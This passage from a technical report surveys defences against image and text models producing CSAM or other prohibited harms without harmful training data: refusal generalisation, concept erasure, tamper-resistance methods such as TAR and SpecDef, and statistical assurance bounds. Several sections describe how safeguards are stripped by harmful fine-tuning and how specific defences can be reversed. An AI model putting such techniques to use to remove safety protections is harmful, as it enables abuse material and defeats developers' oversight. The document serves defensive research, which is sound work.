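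The studies of deliberative alignment described above were easier tests, because their training data covered many kinds of harm. Pathmanathan and Huang tested on benchmarks that share no prompts with their training data, but that data covered harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm and several other categories. Kumarage and colleagues report better safety on real conversations from outside their training set. Four of their five policies concern harm, and none of those four is specifically about sexual content, but their training requests covered 14 areas of harm, so the model was trained on many subjects that the policies did not name.

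Some per-category figures come from OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard. The company had fine-tuned the models to label content, not to refuse requests, and then checked how they behaved as ordinary chatbots. The table gives the share of responses that were not unsafe, before and after that training, on conversations meant to resemble real use:

| Category | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after | Larger model, before | Larger model, after |
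|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 86.6% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Illegal sexual content | 85.2% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Threatening hate | 82.9% | 79.7% | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| Violent crime | 74.4% | 65.7% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| Self-harm instructions | 89.9% | 86.0% | 91.0% | 83.1% |

Training for one task changed refusals on another, but the size and direction of the change varied. The smaller model became much safer on sexual content involving minors, while the larger one became slightly less safe. An improvement in the average may therefore not extend to every category, which is a reason to test each prohibited harm separately where the law permits. These results don't test held-out categories, because the original models had already learned to refuse all of these things, and OpenAI does not report how many conversations each figure is based on.

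### One harm signal or several

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that its refusals are likely to generalise. Learning to refuse one kind of harm might well extend to the rest if the model represents all harm in the same way. But if it represents each kind separately, training it to refuse requests about fraud may do little to make it refuse requests about child abuse.

Park and colleagues studied this in three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each of the 11 categories, they averaged the model's internal activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over the matched harmless ones. The result is a direction, v_c, that points from harmless to harmful within category c. They calculated a general direction, v_g, in the same way from a mixture of all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

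r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u, where u is v_g rescaled to length 1.

The remainder, r_c, is specific to the category. To test whether it represents harm, the researchers gave the models harmless instructions, added r_c to the activations and asked whether the instruction could cause harm. With r_c for hate or adult sexual content, the models answered yes far more often than without it. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations, and there was little or none for the other categories. This order was similar across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

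So the models have a general signal for harm, and some categories also have their own. Refusals followed a less regular pattern. In one model, Qwen2.5, the direction for hate raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time, while the direction for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by only 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A model can apparently classify something as harmful without refusing to help with it.

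The small effect for child abuse may mean that the general signal captures most of the harm in that category, in which case refusals learned from lawful examples of other harms might extend to it. But the mixture behind the general direction included child abuse, and the researchers used only harmful requests that the models already refused, so the experiment only describes models that have already learned about every category. A more informative version would calculate the general direction from ten categories and test it on the eleventh, preferably in a model whose safety training also left out that category.

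### Erasing a concept by its name

Developers can try to remove a concept from a trained image generator using only the concept's name. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published the best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It uses what the model has already learned about the concept, so developers don't need to collect images of it.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a partly formed image. Let x be such an image, c the concept's name, ε*(x, c) the original model's prediction when the prompt is c, and ε*(x) its prediction with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the name pulls the image. ESD trains a copy of the model, ε, to go the opposite way by minimising

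‖ε(x, c) − [ε*(x) − η(ε*(x, c) − ε*(x))]‖²,

where η sets the strength of the push. Suppose that for one pixel the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the name, and η is 1. The name pulls the prediction up by 0.3, so the copy learns to predict −0.1.

ESD makes the partly formed images x during training by prompting the copy with the concept's name and running it part of the way from random noise to a picture. The result ranges from nearly all noise, if the run stops early, to a nearly finished image of what the developer wants to erase, if it stops late. In Stable Diffusion, x is a compressed code. Training never has to turn this code into a visible picture, but a standard component of the model could.

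Running ESD on a concept's name makes the model begin producing that concept many times over. This hardly matters for an artist's style, but if the concept is CSAM, courts would have to decide whether a half-finished, compressed image counts as generation, and few companies would want to be the test case. A developer could more safely erase a lawful component, such as adult nudity, but the model would also lose that component's legitimate uses.

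Newer methods avoid the problem by working only with text. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, present a method called BLOCK. In current image generators, a narrow layer carries information from the text encoder to the network that draws the picture. BLOCK replaces it with a new layer that imitates the old one but passes the information through a large set of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an input t from the text encoder, the new layer computes

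z = TopK(A t + a), and then output = B z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts A, B, a and b until the output matches that of the old layer. It needs only prompts, the text encoder and the old layer, so the image model doesn't have to run. The researchers then find the features that respond to the concept's name and redirect them.

Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two versions of Infinity. On FLUX, which has 12 billion parameters, it removed artistic styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods, and it withstood prompts designed to bring the concept back. These are among the strongest erasure results on current models, but they concern styles and objects, which are simpler than CSAM. Kumar and colleagues call the change permanent because there is no separate filter to detach. This protection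 is limited when the original model is already public, because anyone can copy the old layer back.

A name is also a poor way to specify a forbidden combination, because the model may have learned the parts under other names. Erasing the words "child sexual abuse" would leave "child" and "sexual content" intact. Removing the obvious words may not be enough even for a single concept. Nguyen and Patel found that in one widely used text encoder, the representation of "woman" takes on the meaning of "naked" when both appear in a prompt. An earlier method that neutralised only the flagged words therefore failed on FLUX.

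Success is also hard to measure. Researchers usually prompt the edited model and count how often the concept appears, which a developer isn't permitted to do for CSAM. A developer could check that adult nudity had disappeared, but later fine-tuning may bring it back. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used ESD to suppress nudity and other explicit content, then fine-tuned the model on harmless Pokémon pictures. In one set-up, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20%.

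## Tamper-resistance without the harmful data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo the developer's safeguards by training it further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it hosts the model, but no developer can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

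An attacker with enough data and computing time can undo any safeguard, so tamper-resistance can only raise the amount needed. Researchers usually measure that amount in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a small batch of examples.

### Rehearsing the attack

An obvious way to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning is to simulate that fine-tuning during training. Peter Henderson and colleagues did this in 2023 with what they called self-destructing models. They used meta-learning, which optimizes how a model will respond to later training. Researchers normally use it to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but Henderson's group used it to find weights from which an older kind of language model, similar to Google's BERT, would learn a harmful task badly.

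Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to the kind of model behind modern chatbots. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an attack at random from a prepared set and fine-tune a copy of the model with it.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles harmful data.
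3. Adjust the original weights so that the attacked copy would do worse.
4. Adjust them on ordinary data too, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ); D_harm) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, D_harm is data from the harmful subject, and D_retain is ordinary data. L_TR is low when the attacked model does badly on the harmful subject, and L_retain is low when the original model still does well on everything else.

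The choice of L_TR strongly affects how well the defense works. Henderson's group had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction errors. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success training the attacked model to be maximally uncertain about the next word, which eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

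Simulating the attack and checking whether it succeeded both require data on the harmful subject. Developers can use the lawful precursor material in WMDP for weapons knowledge, but they would have to train an image model on CSAM to rehearse an attack that uses CSAM.

Newer methods have not removed this requirement. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert a fixed layer that stops harmful training examples from changing the layers before it. Let h be the row of numbers that represents one token when it reaches the layer. The layer's output is

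O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h,

where W is a matrix that the developer chooses. During training, a signal called the gradient travels backwards through the network and tells each layer how to change. Every term of the gradient at this layer contains hW or hWᵀ, so if both are zero, the earlier layers learn nothing from the example.

To find W, the developer runs harmful examples through the model and looks for directions in which all their representations are zero. Suppose each representation had only three numbers and every harmful one had the form (a, b, 0). W could then keep only the third number, making hW zero for harmful examples but not for a benign one such as (1, 1, 2). In real data, hW may not be exactly zero for harmful examples, so the developer blocks every example for which hW is below a threshold, which it sets using harmful data it holds. A second component undoes the layer's effect on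 the model's ordinary output.

The protection extends to new harmful examples from the same distribution as the developer's own. In six combinations of model and dataset, Huang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about as often after harmful fine-tuning as before release. But they assume that the attacker has only about 100 harmful examples and cannot remove or replace the protected layer. The second assumption excludes the ordinary case in which a developer publishes all the weights.

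### How well current defences hold up

Casper and colleagues write that researchers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when other groups test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

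In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They graded each model's help with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

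TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not fall on the other two.

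Some defences did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster held one model's score to 0.07, compared with 0.56 without it. A defence this strong could prevent accidental damage to safeguards, but the same model still scored at least 0.82 under the full attack.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found one reason why published results can look better than they should. They retrained protected models on biology and varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A model protected by TAR scored only 31% on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but passed 60% in about 66 steps at the highest. An unprotected model passed 60% in ten steps at the highest rate, so TAR did slow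 relearning, though by far less than a test at the lowest rate would have suggested.

Even developers who have harmful data, or a good proxy for it, have not solved tamper-resistance, so a method that avoids harmful data does not have to be very strong to match their methods.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned a dangerous subject would be harder to retrain. Fine-tuning for safety may leave most of the knowledge in place, where further training can quickly uncover it. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

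Their filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from the WMDP biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the data, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then judged the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

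O'Brien and colleagues used the filter to train models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

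The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods, such as circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

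Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result with the same strictly filtered model. At their highest learning rate, it reached 62% on the WMDP biology questions after about 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had relied on harder subsets of the benchmark because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set. Rosati and colleagues' test was easier to pass without real knowledge, so test-taking tricks may explain part of the rise, but choosing the longest answer would not have been enough to reach 62%. The figure of 10,000 steps applies to the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

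Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, so anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They do not know how much an attacker could achieve with less data or poorer data.

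The defence fails when somebody supplies the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract, and the models did well when they had it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the abstract. An attacker who already has the right document gains less from a model, since a person could also read it. But experts are better than novices at finding and using documents, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject has similar difficulty.

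O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than keep models ignorant, by training them on deliberately false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because they became better at guessing.

### Why a combination of concepts is different

Filtering protects against some harms better than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime, which require no particular facts. Casper and colleagues similarly see better results for whole fields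 of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies.

A forbidden combination of concepts resembles a tendency in that a model can produce it without having seen an example. If the model already knows both concepts, an attacker only has to strengthen its ability to combine them. By contrast, a model that has never read the melting point of an obscure compound usually cannot work it out from unrelated text, so an attacker has to supply it. Supplying one melting point does little to reveal the next, so the attacker's work grows with the size of the missing subject.

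The closest equivalent to removing a science would be to remove one of the parts completely, as with the child filters described earlier. A shortage of data may protect a biology model, but it would not protect a model filtered this way, because images of a lawful concept are easy to obtain. Consistent with this, Cretu and colleagues easily undid their own filtering by changing the weights.

The difference between facts and combinations may also shrink as models improve. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred general knowledge from clues scattered through their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could arise from documents that a filter correctly passes. A model that reasons well enough could reconstruct some of the science that was filtered out from the data that remained.

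### Making all fine-tuning hard

A developer that cannot describe or collect the harmful data could try to make the model resist all fine-tuning. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP).

The developer first trains the model for 500 steps and notes which weights have the largest gradients. Once this set is stable, the developer fixes it as a "mask" covering 70% of the weights. The rest of pretraining changes only these weights, while the other 30% stay frozen at their starting values. The developer then publishes all the weights but keeps the mask secret. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the mask will also change the frozen 30%, which Wang and colleagues expect to disrupt what the model has learned. The developer can give the mask to trusted users, who then change only the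 weights inside it.

Wang and colleagues tested PMP on GLUE, an older collection of language tests. The table gives results for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning all its weights without the mask:

| Test | Random guessing | Before, standard | Before, PMP | After, standard | After, PMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 50% | 50.7% | 50.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
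| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50% | 36.8% | 38.7% | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 33% | 36.8% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 50% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| Inference (RTE) | 50% | 52.7% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 46.6% |

The fine-tuned PMP model averaged nine percentage points below the standard one across the nine GLUE scores. It still learned a great deal, and its score on duplicate questions, for example, roughly doubled. A gap of this size would inconvenience an attacker but not stop one.

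Wang and colleagues conclude that PMP preserves the model's original abilities, but both models scored close to chance on most of these tests even before fine-tuning. They had trained on only about 160 million tokens, less than 1/3,000 as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Freezing 30% of the weights might do much more damage to the abilities of a more capable model.

The theoretical argument for PMP also has a gap. Wang and colleagues estimate how one fine-tuning step of size η changes the pretraining loss, the model's average error on its original task. Their estimate has one term proportional to η and another proportional to η². They argue that the second term is positive, so fine-tuning without the mask damages the model. But they concede that the first term could have either sign, and for small steps it is normally larger. The frozen weights never reached their best values in pretraining,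 so changing them might improve the model.

All the GLUE tests are benign, so every point lost in the table is a loss for legitimate users. Wang and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning. Users with the mask generally did as well as or better than those without it, though the mask only partly made up for the damage. The developer would also have to trust every user who has the mask not to leak it. Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders could not work out the mask from the gradients. But their plot of the gradients omits values near zero, which they say belong mostly to frozen weights, so the mask may be easier to infer than they suggest.

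### Convergence and the condition number

A more selective defence would slow harmful fine-tuning and leave other fine-tuning alone. The speed of training depends partly on how the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, varies with the model's weights. Near its minimum, the loss often resembles a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training steps must be small enough not to overshoot on the steep sides, which makes progress along the floor slow.

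The condition number κ is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the shallowest. For a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss and the best fixed step size, basic gradient descent guarantees that the distance to the minimum shrinks at each step by a factor of at least

(κ − 1) / (κ + 1).

With κ = 10 this factor is 9/11, or about 0.82. A hundredfold reduction in error then takes 23 steps in the worst case, because (9/11)^23 is just under 0.01. With κ = 1,000 the factor is 999/1,001, and the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps. The number of steps rises roughly in proportion to κ.

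Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use this to define an immunised model. Its condition number should be much higher for the harmful task than it would be without the model's features, and no higher for the original task, on which the model should still perform well. They assume that the attacker keeps the model's features fixed and trains only a new final layer. For a linear model with features θ and a dataset X, the curvature is then given by the matrix

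H = θᵀ K θ, where K = XᵀX.

K records how much the data vary in each direction. The developer can change θ but not K, and the same θ must be used for both the original and the harmful data.

Suppose the inputs have two features. K has the values 1 and 10 along them for the original data and 10 and 1 for the harmful data, so κ is 10 for both. If θ multiplies the first feature by √10 and leaves the second alone, the original data's values become 10 and 10, and the harmful data's become 100 and 1. κ is now 1 for the original task and 100 for the harmful one. By the formula above, a hundredfold reduction in error on the harmful task takes 231 steps instead of 23.

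This works because the two datasets vary in different directions. If both had the values 1 and 10, every choice of θ would give them the same condition number, and the developer could not slow training on one without slowing training on the other. Zheng and colleagues prove a general formula for the curvature and conclude from it that the strength of immunisation depends on the angles between the two datasets' main directions.

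Their method needs the harmful inputs only to calculate K, and doesn't need their labels. A proxy must therefore vary along the same directions as the real harmful data, and by similar relative amounts. It isn't enough for the proxy to look like the harm to a person. Suppose the values of 10 and 1 in the example came from a proxy, and the real harmful data had the values 1 and 10. The immunised model would then have a condition number of 1 for the real harm instead of 10, so the defence would have made the harm easier to learn, even though the developer's tests on the proxy would show a success.

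A combination of lawful concepts may be especially hard to separate in this way. Images of the combination probably vary in many of the same directions as images of its parts. If the parts are in the original data, the angles could therefore be small, but measuring them would require the forbidden images.

The experiments support the theory on harmless tasks. In a regression on house prices, immunisation raised the condition number about 19-fold for the "harmful" task and cut it to about a twentieth for the original task. For image models trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, Zheng and colleagues treated recognising car models as the harmful task. Its condition number rose 2.4-fold in one network and 7.9-fold in another. The first network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the second network's rose by one percentage point. A training run that takes eight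 times as long is unlikely to deter a determined attacker, and the theory does not cover attackers who also change the features.

### Slowing every kind of training

Rosati and colleagues' method needs no harmful data because it slows all fine-tuning. It changes a model's weights without changing its outputs. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, with both weights equal to 1. Changing them to 1,000 and 0.001 leaves every output the same. But if the loss is ½(w₂w₁x − y)², its curvature with respect to w₂ is (w₁x)², which is now a million times larger. A learning rate that was safe before would now send w₂ far past its best value, so the attacker must use a rate about a million times smaller. In a network with many weights, such a low rate leaves most of them almost unchanged.

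Rosati and colleagues call such changes spectral reparameterisation. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The researchers prove that a large singular value can force the loss to have high curvature. Their algorithm, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. This took under 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters.

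With α at 10,000, attempts to retrain an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on biology broke the model at every learning rate tested, usually within about ten steps. Much larger multipliers changed scores on standard benchmarks by no more than about one point. The researchers also tested a version of Stable Diffusion from which ESD had erased nudity. A program that counts nude body parts found 346 in images from the original model and 59 after erasure. Fine-tuning brought the count back to 311 without SpecDef, but with SpecDef it remained at zero. The researchers count it as a success when fine-tuning ruins the model, so these results do not show that a legitimate user could still fine-tune the model for other purposes.

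They then prove that an informed attacker can reverse the effect. Under common assumptions about how networks are built, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers to share the stretching. If M is a million, k = 3 reduces it to 100. If the developer squares M to a trillion, the attacker needs k = 6 to reach 100 again. The developer has to increase the multiplier exponentially to make the number of layers the attacker adds grow linearly.

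In a test on a small model with every layer protected, undoing SpecDef made the model about four times larger for α = 100,000 and ten times larger for α = 10 million. At the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues say SpecDef is still not secure, because someone who recognises the inserted layers can recombine them with the originals.

They conclude that slowing convergence can prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or computing power, but cannot protect against capable attackers. Their proof covers methods that work by raising curvature. Condition-number immunisation seems to be one, and PMP may be another, since Wang and colleagues also attribute its effect to steep directions in the loss. The proof does not apply to filtering, which works by withholding information.

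### Allowing two concepts but not their combination

A useful defence against CSAM would let people fine-tune an image model on pictures of children, or on lawful adult content, but would stop a model trained on both from combining them. None of the methods above does this. Filtering removes a concept for everyone, while PMP and SpecDef obstruct both lawful and unlawful training.

The condition number cannot solve the problem in the simple linear case either. If an attacker trains on two datasets at once, the curvature in each direction is the sum of the curvatures for the two. Let these range from a_min to a_max for one dataset and from b_min to b_max for the other. The joint condition number is then at most

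(a_max + b_max) / (a_min + b_min),

which can never exceed the larger of the two separate condition numbers. Joint training may even be easier. Datasets with curvatures of 10 and 1 and of 1 and 10 each have a condition number of 10, but their sum has curvatures of 11 and 11 and a condition number of 1. The argument assumes that both datasets vary along every feature. If they don't, joint training can be slower than either task alone, but an attacker could avoid the delay by training on one dataset at a time.

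Sequential training is a problem for any selective defence. One person could fine-tune a model on the first concept and publish it, and another could then fine-tune that version on the second. Each run would be lawful on its own. To prevent the combination, the developer would have to design the original weights so that learning either concept made the other harder to learn, or kept the two apart inside the model.

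A developer could try to train such weights by rehearsing the joint attack, as TAR does, using only lawful images of each concept. But a successful rehearsal would create a copy of the model that might be able to produce CSAM, and the developer could not lawfully test whether it can. Researchers could begin with a harmless pair of concepts, such as blond hair and eyeglasses. They would try to train a model that can learn either trait but does not draw them together after learning both, and they could lawfully count how often it fails. None of the groups discussed here reports testing a defence this way.

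## What can be known without a true example

Assurance is justified confidence, with its limits stated, that a defence works against the real harm. A developer can have excellent evidence that a detector rarely bothers ordinary users and almost none that it catches what it is meant to catch. Separating four claims helps to keep such evidence apart:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
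| The detector flags at most a stated share of benign inputs | Fresh benign data |
| The defence works on the proxy | Fresh proxy examples |
| The defence works on the real harm | Real examples, or proxy results plus an assumption that connects the proxy to the harm |
| The defence works against someone trying to defeat it | Attacks that adapt to the defence, and somebody able to judge what the attacker obtained |

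A developer can lawfully establish the claims about benign inputs and about proxies with fairly modest resources. Most published results support only those two claims, although readers usually care about the others.

### A guaranteed false positive rate

Conformal calibration turns the scores of any detector into a threshold with a known limit on false positives. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use for finding outliers. The developer trains the detector on part of its benign data, then uses it to score the rest, called the calibration set. Let s(x) be the score of an input x, with lower scores more suspicious. For n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

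p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration inputs that score s(x) or lower) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α, the false positive rate that the developer is willing to accept.

With 19 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the detector flags a new input only if it scores lower than all 19. If the new input is benign, all 20 inputs come from the same source and each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a false positive is one in 20. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the detector flags a new input that ranks among the ten lowest of 1,000, which happens to 1% of benign inputs. This guarantee does not depend on how the benign data is distributed or how good the detector is, and it would hold even if the detector's scores were random.

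Very low false-positive rates require large calibration sets. According to *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), with n calibration inputs, the chance of flagging a benign input lies between α and the nearest multiple of 1/(n + 1) below it. With 500 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so a detector with α set to 0.1% would never flag anything.

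The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but a chatbot's traffic may not. If a developer calibrates in July and chemistry students return in September, benign prompts may start to score lower and the false positive rate may rise above α. The developer can check for this by recalibrating on recent traffic, provided it can tell that the traffic is benign. Harmful inputs may also be hidden in the calibration set. If they had the ten lowest scores out of 999, the 1% threshold would flag only inputs at least as suspicious as those, and milder cases would pass.

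Bates and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 inputs and α = 1%, the true false positive rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that its own rate was below 1%, a developer could flag the five lowest ranks instead of the ten lowest. That would halve the average false positive rate, but the detector would probably miss more harm. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give this kind of confidence at every threshold simultaneously.

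Testing many inputs against one calibration set creates a further problem, because an unlucky set affects all the p-values together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main challenge in testing many inputs. An operator might, for example, use Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, to test whether a day's traffic contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a Fisher test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20.5% of the time.

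The paper proves that another standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, still limits the expected share of flags that are false. But when harms are rare, and nearly all flags would otherwise be wrong, the procedure needs a great deal of data. In the earlier example of a million images with ten harmful ones, if the operator wants at most 10% of flags to be false, the procedure would flag ten images only if each had a p-value of at most 10% × 10/1,000,000, or one in a million. P-values that small require about a million calibration images, and the harmful images would have to score lower than all of them.

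Newer bounds on false flags, such as those in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), allow the outliers to come from any distributions, which suits a developer who knows nothing about the harmful inputs. For the same reason, the bounds give no information about the miss rate, and they hold even for a detector that catches no harm.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

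Two worlds could have identical benign data, proxies, written rules and lawful test results, and differ only in their real harmful inputs. A developer would build the same detector in both, because everything that goes into it is the same.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, benign inputs are centred on 0 and the proxy on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags everything above 1.64 has a false positive rate of 5% and misses about 0.9% of the proxy. In world A, the real harm is centred on 5 and the detector misses 0.04% of it. In world B, the real harm is centred on −1 and the detector misses 99.6% of it. Two such worlds exist for any detector that flags some inputs and passes others, because the real harm could lie entirely among the inputs it flags or entirely among those it passes.

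No other analysis of the same data can solve this problem. Suppose an auditor calculates an upper limit on the miss rate from the shared data alone, using a method whose limit is correct at least 95% of the time in every possible world. If the detector misses everything, the method must return a limit of 100% at least 95% of the time. The auditor would have the same data if the detector missed nothing, so the method would return 100% just as often in that case. The learnability theorems described earlier give a similar result for training.

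The two worlds need not be equally likely. World B would require the harmful inputs to look less suspicious than most ordinary ones, and a developer who has read the legal definition of CSAM has good reason to doubt that. But that reason comes from knowledge about the harm, not from the benign data or the proxy tests. Assurance about the miss rate can therefore be no stronger than the grounds for some assumption about the harm. A similar two-world argument could be made against any prediction from past experience.

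### Assumptions that would break the tie

A developer might assume that a detector's features separate harmful inputs from benign ones. If every harmful input falls on the flagged side of the threshold, the miss rate is zero. Lawful data can refute the assumption of separation more easily than confirm it. For example, if the features cannot distinguish adults' faces from teenagers' in ordinary photographs, they are unlikely to distinguish them in abuse images. But success on ordinary photographs does not show that the features will also work on abuse images.

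An authorised organisation can check separation directly, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did with real CSAM adapters. Their method caught every one, but they describe the results only as "evidence of separability under the current data conditions", not as proof of near-perfect detection in use. They tested only adapters trained directly on the material, so the results do not cover a user who combines several adapters. The method also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult-content adapters that they had collected from a public platform, and they could not tell whether these were false positives or whether somebody had trained those adapters partly on CSAM.

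A developer can also assume that the harm combines known components, such as a minor and sexually explicit conduct, and can check this by reading the statute. The miss rate of a system that flags an image only when it detects both components is then at most the sum of the two detectors' miss rates, but the developer knows those rates only on lawful images. They can be much higher on real material, as the faceless images in the Brazilian police test showed.

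A developer could instead assume that no kind of harmful input is more than w times as common in real use as in the proxy tests. The real miss rate would then be at most w times the proxy miss rate, or 5% if the proxy miss rate is 0.1% and w is 50. But if offenders use any kind of input that the proxy set lacks, no finite w is large enough. Estimating w also requires real inputs, as with the transfer bound described earlier. Companies see some real prompts on their own services, but they mostly learn about the ones their detectors caught, not the missed ones they need for the estimate.

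### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 independent test prompts from a proxy distribution and the defence stops them all. If its true miss rate on that distribution is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which the probability falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.0998%.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 tests and about 0.01% after 30,000.

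Several ordinary features of testing weaken the bound:

- The prompts may not be independent. If the developer wrote 100 prompts and made 30 variants of each, and the variants of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent results. The bound is then 3%.
- The program that grades the answers may overlook some failures. If it recognises 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.
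- The developer may have repaired the defence after earlier failures and tested it on the same prompts again. The bound then no longer applies, because the defence was fitted to the test. The developer needs new prompts.

Even a flawless test of this kind measures only the miss rate on the proxy distribution. Suppose 1% of real requests are written in a slang that the test authors have never seen, and all of them get through. The real miss rate is then at least 1%, ten times the bound, and the developer could run a million more proxy tests without finding out.

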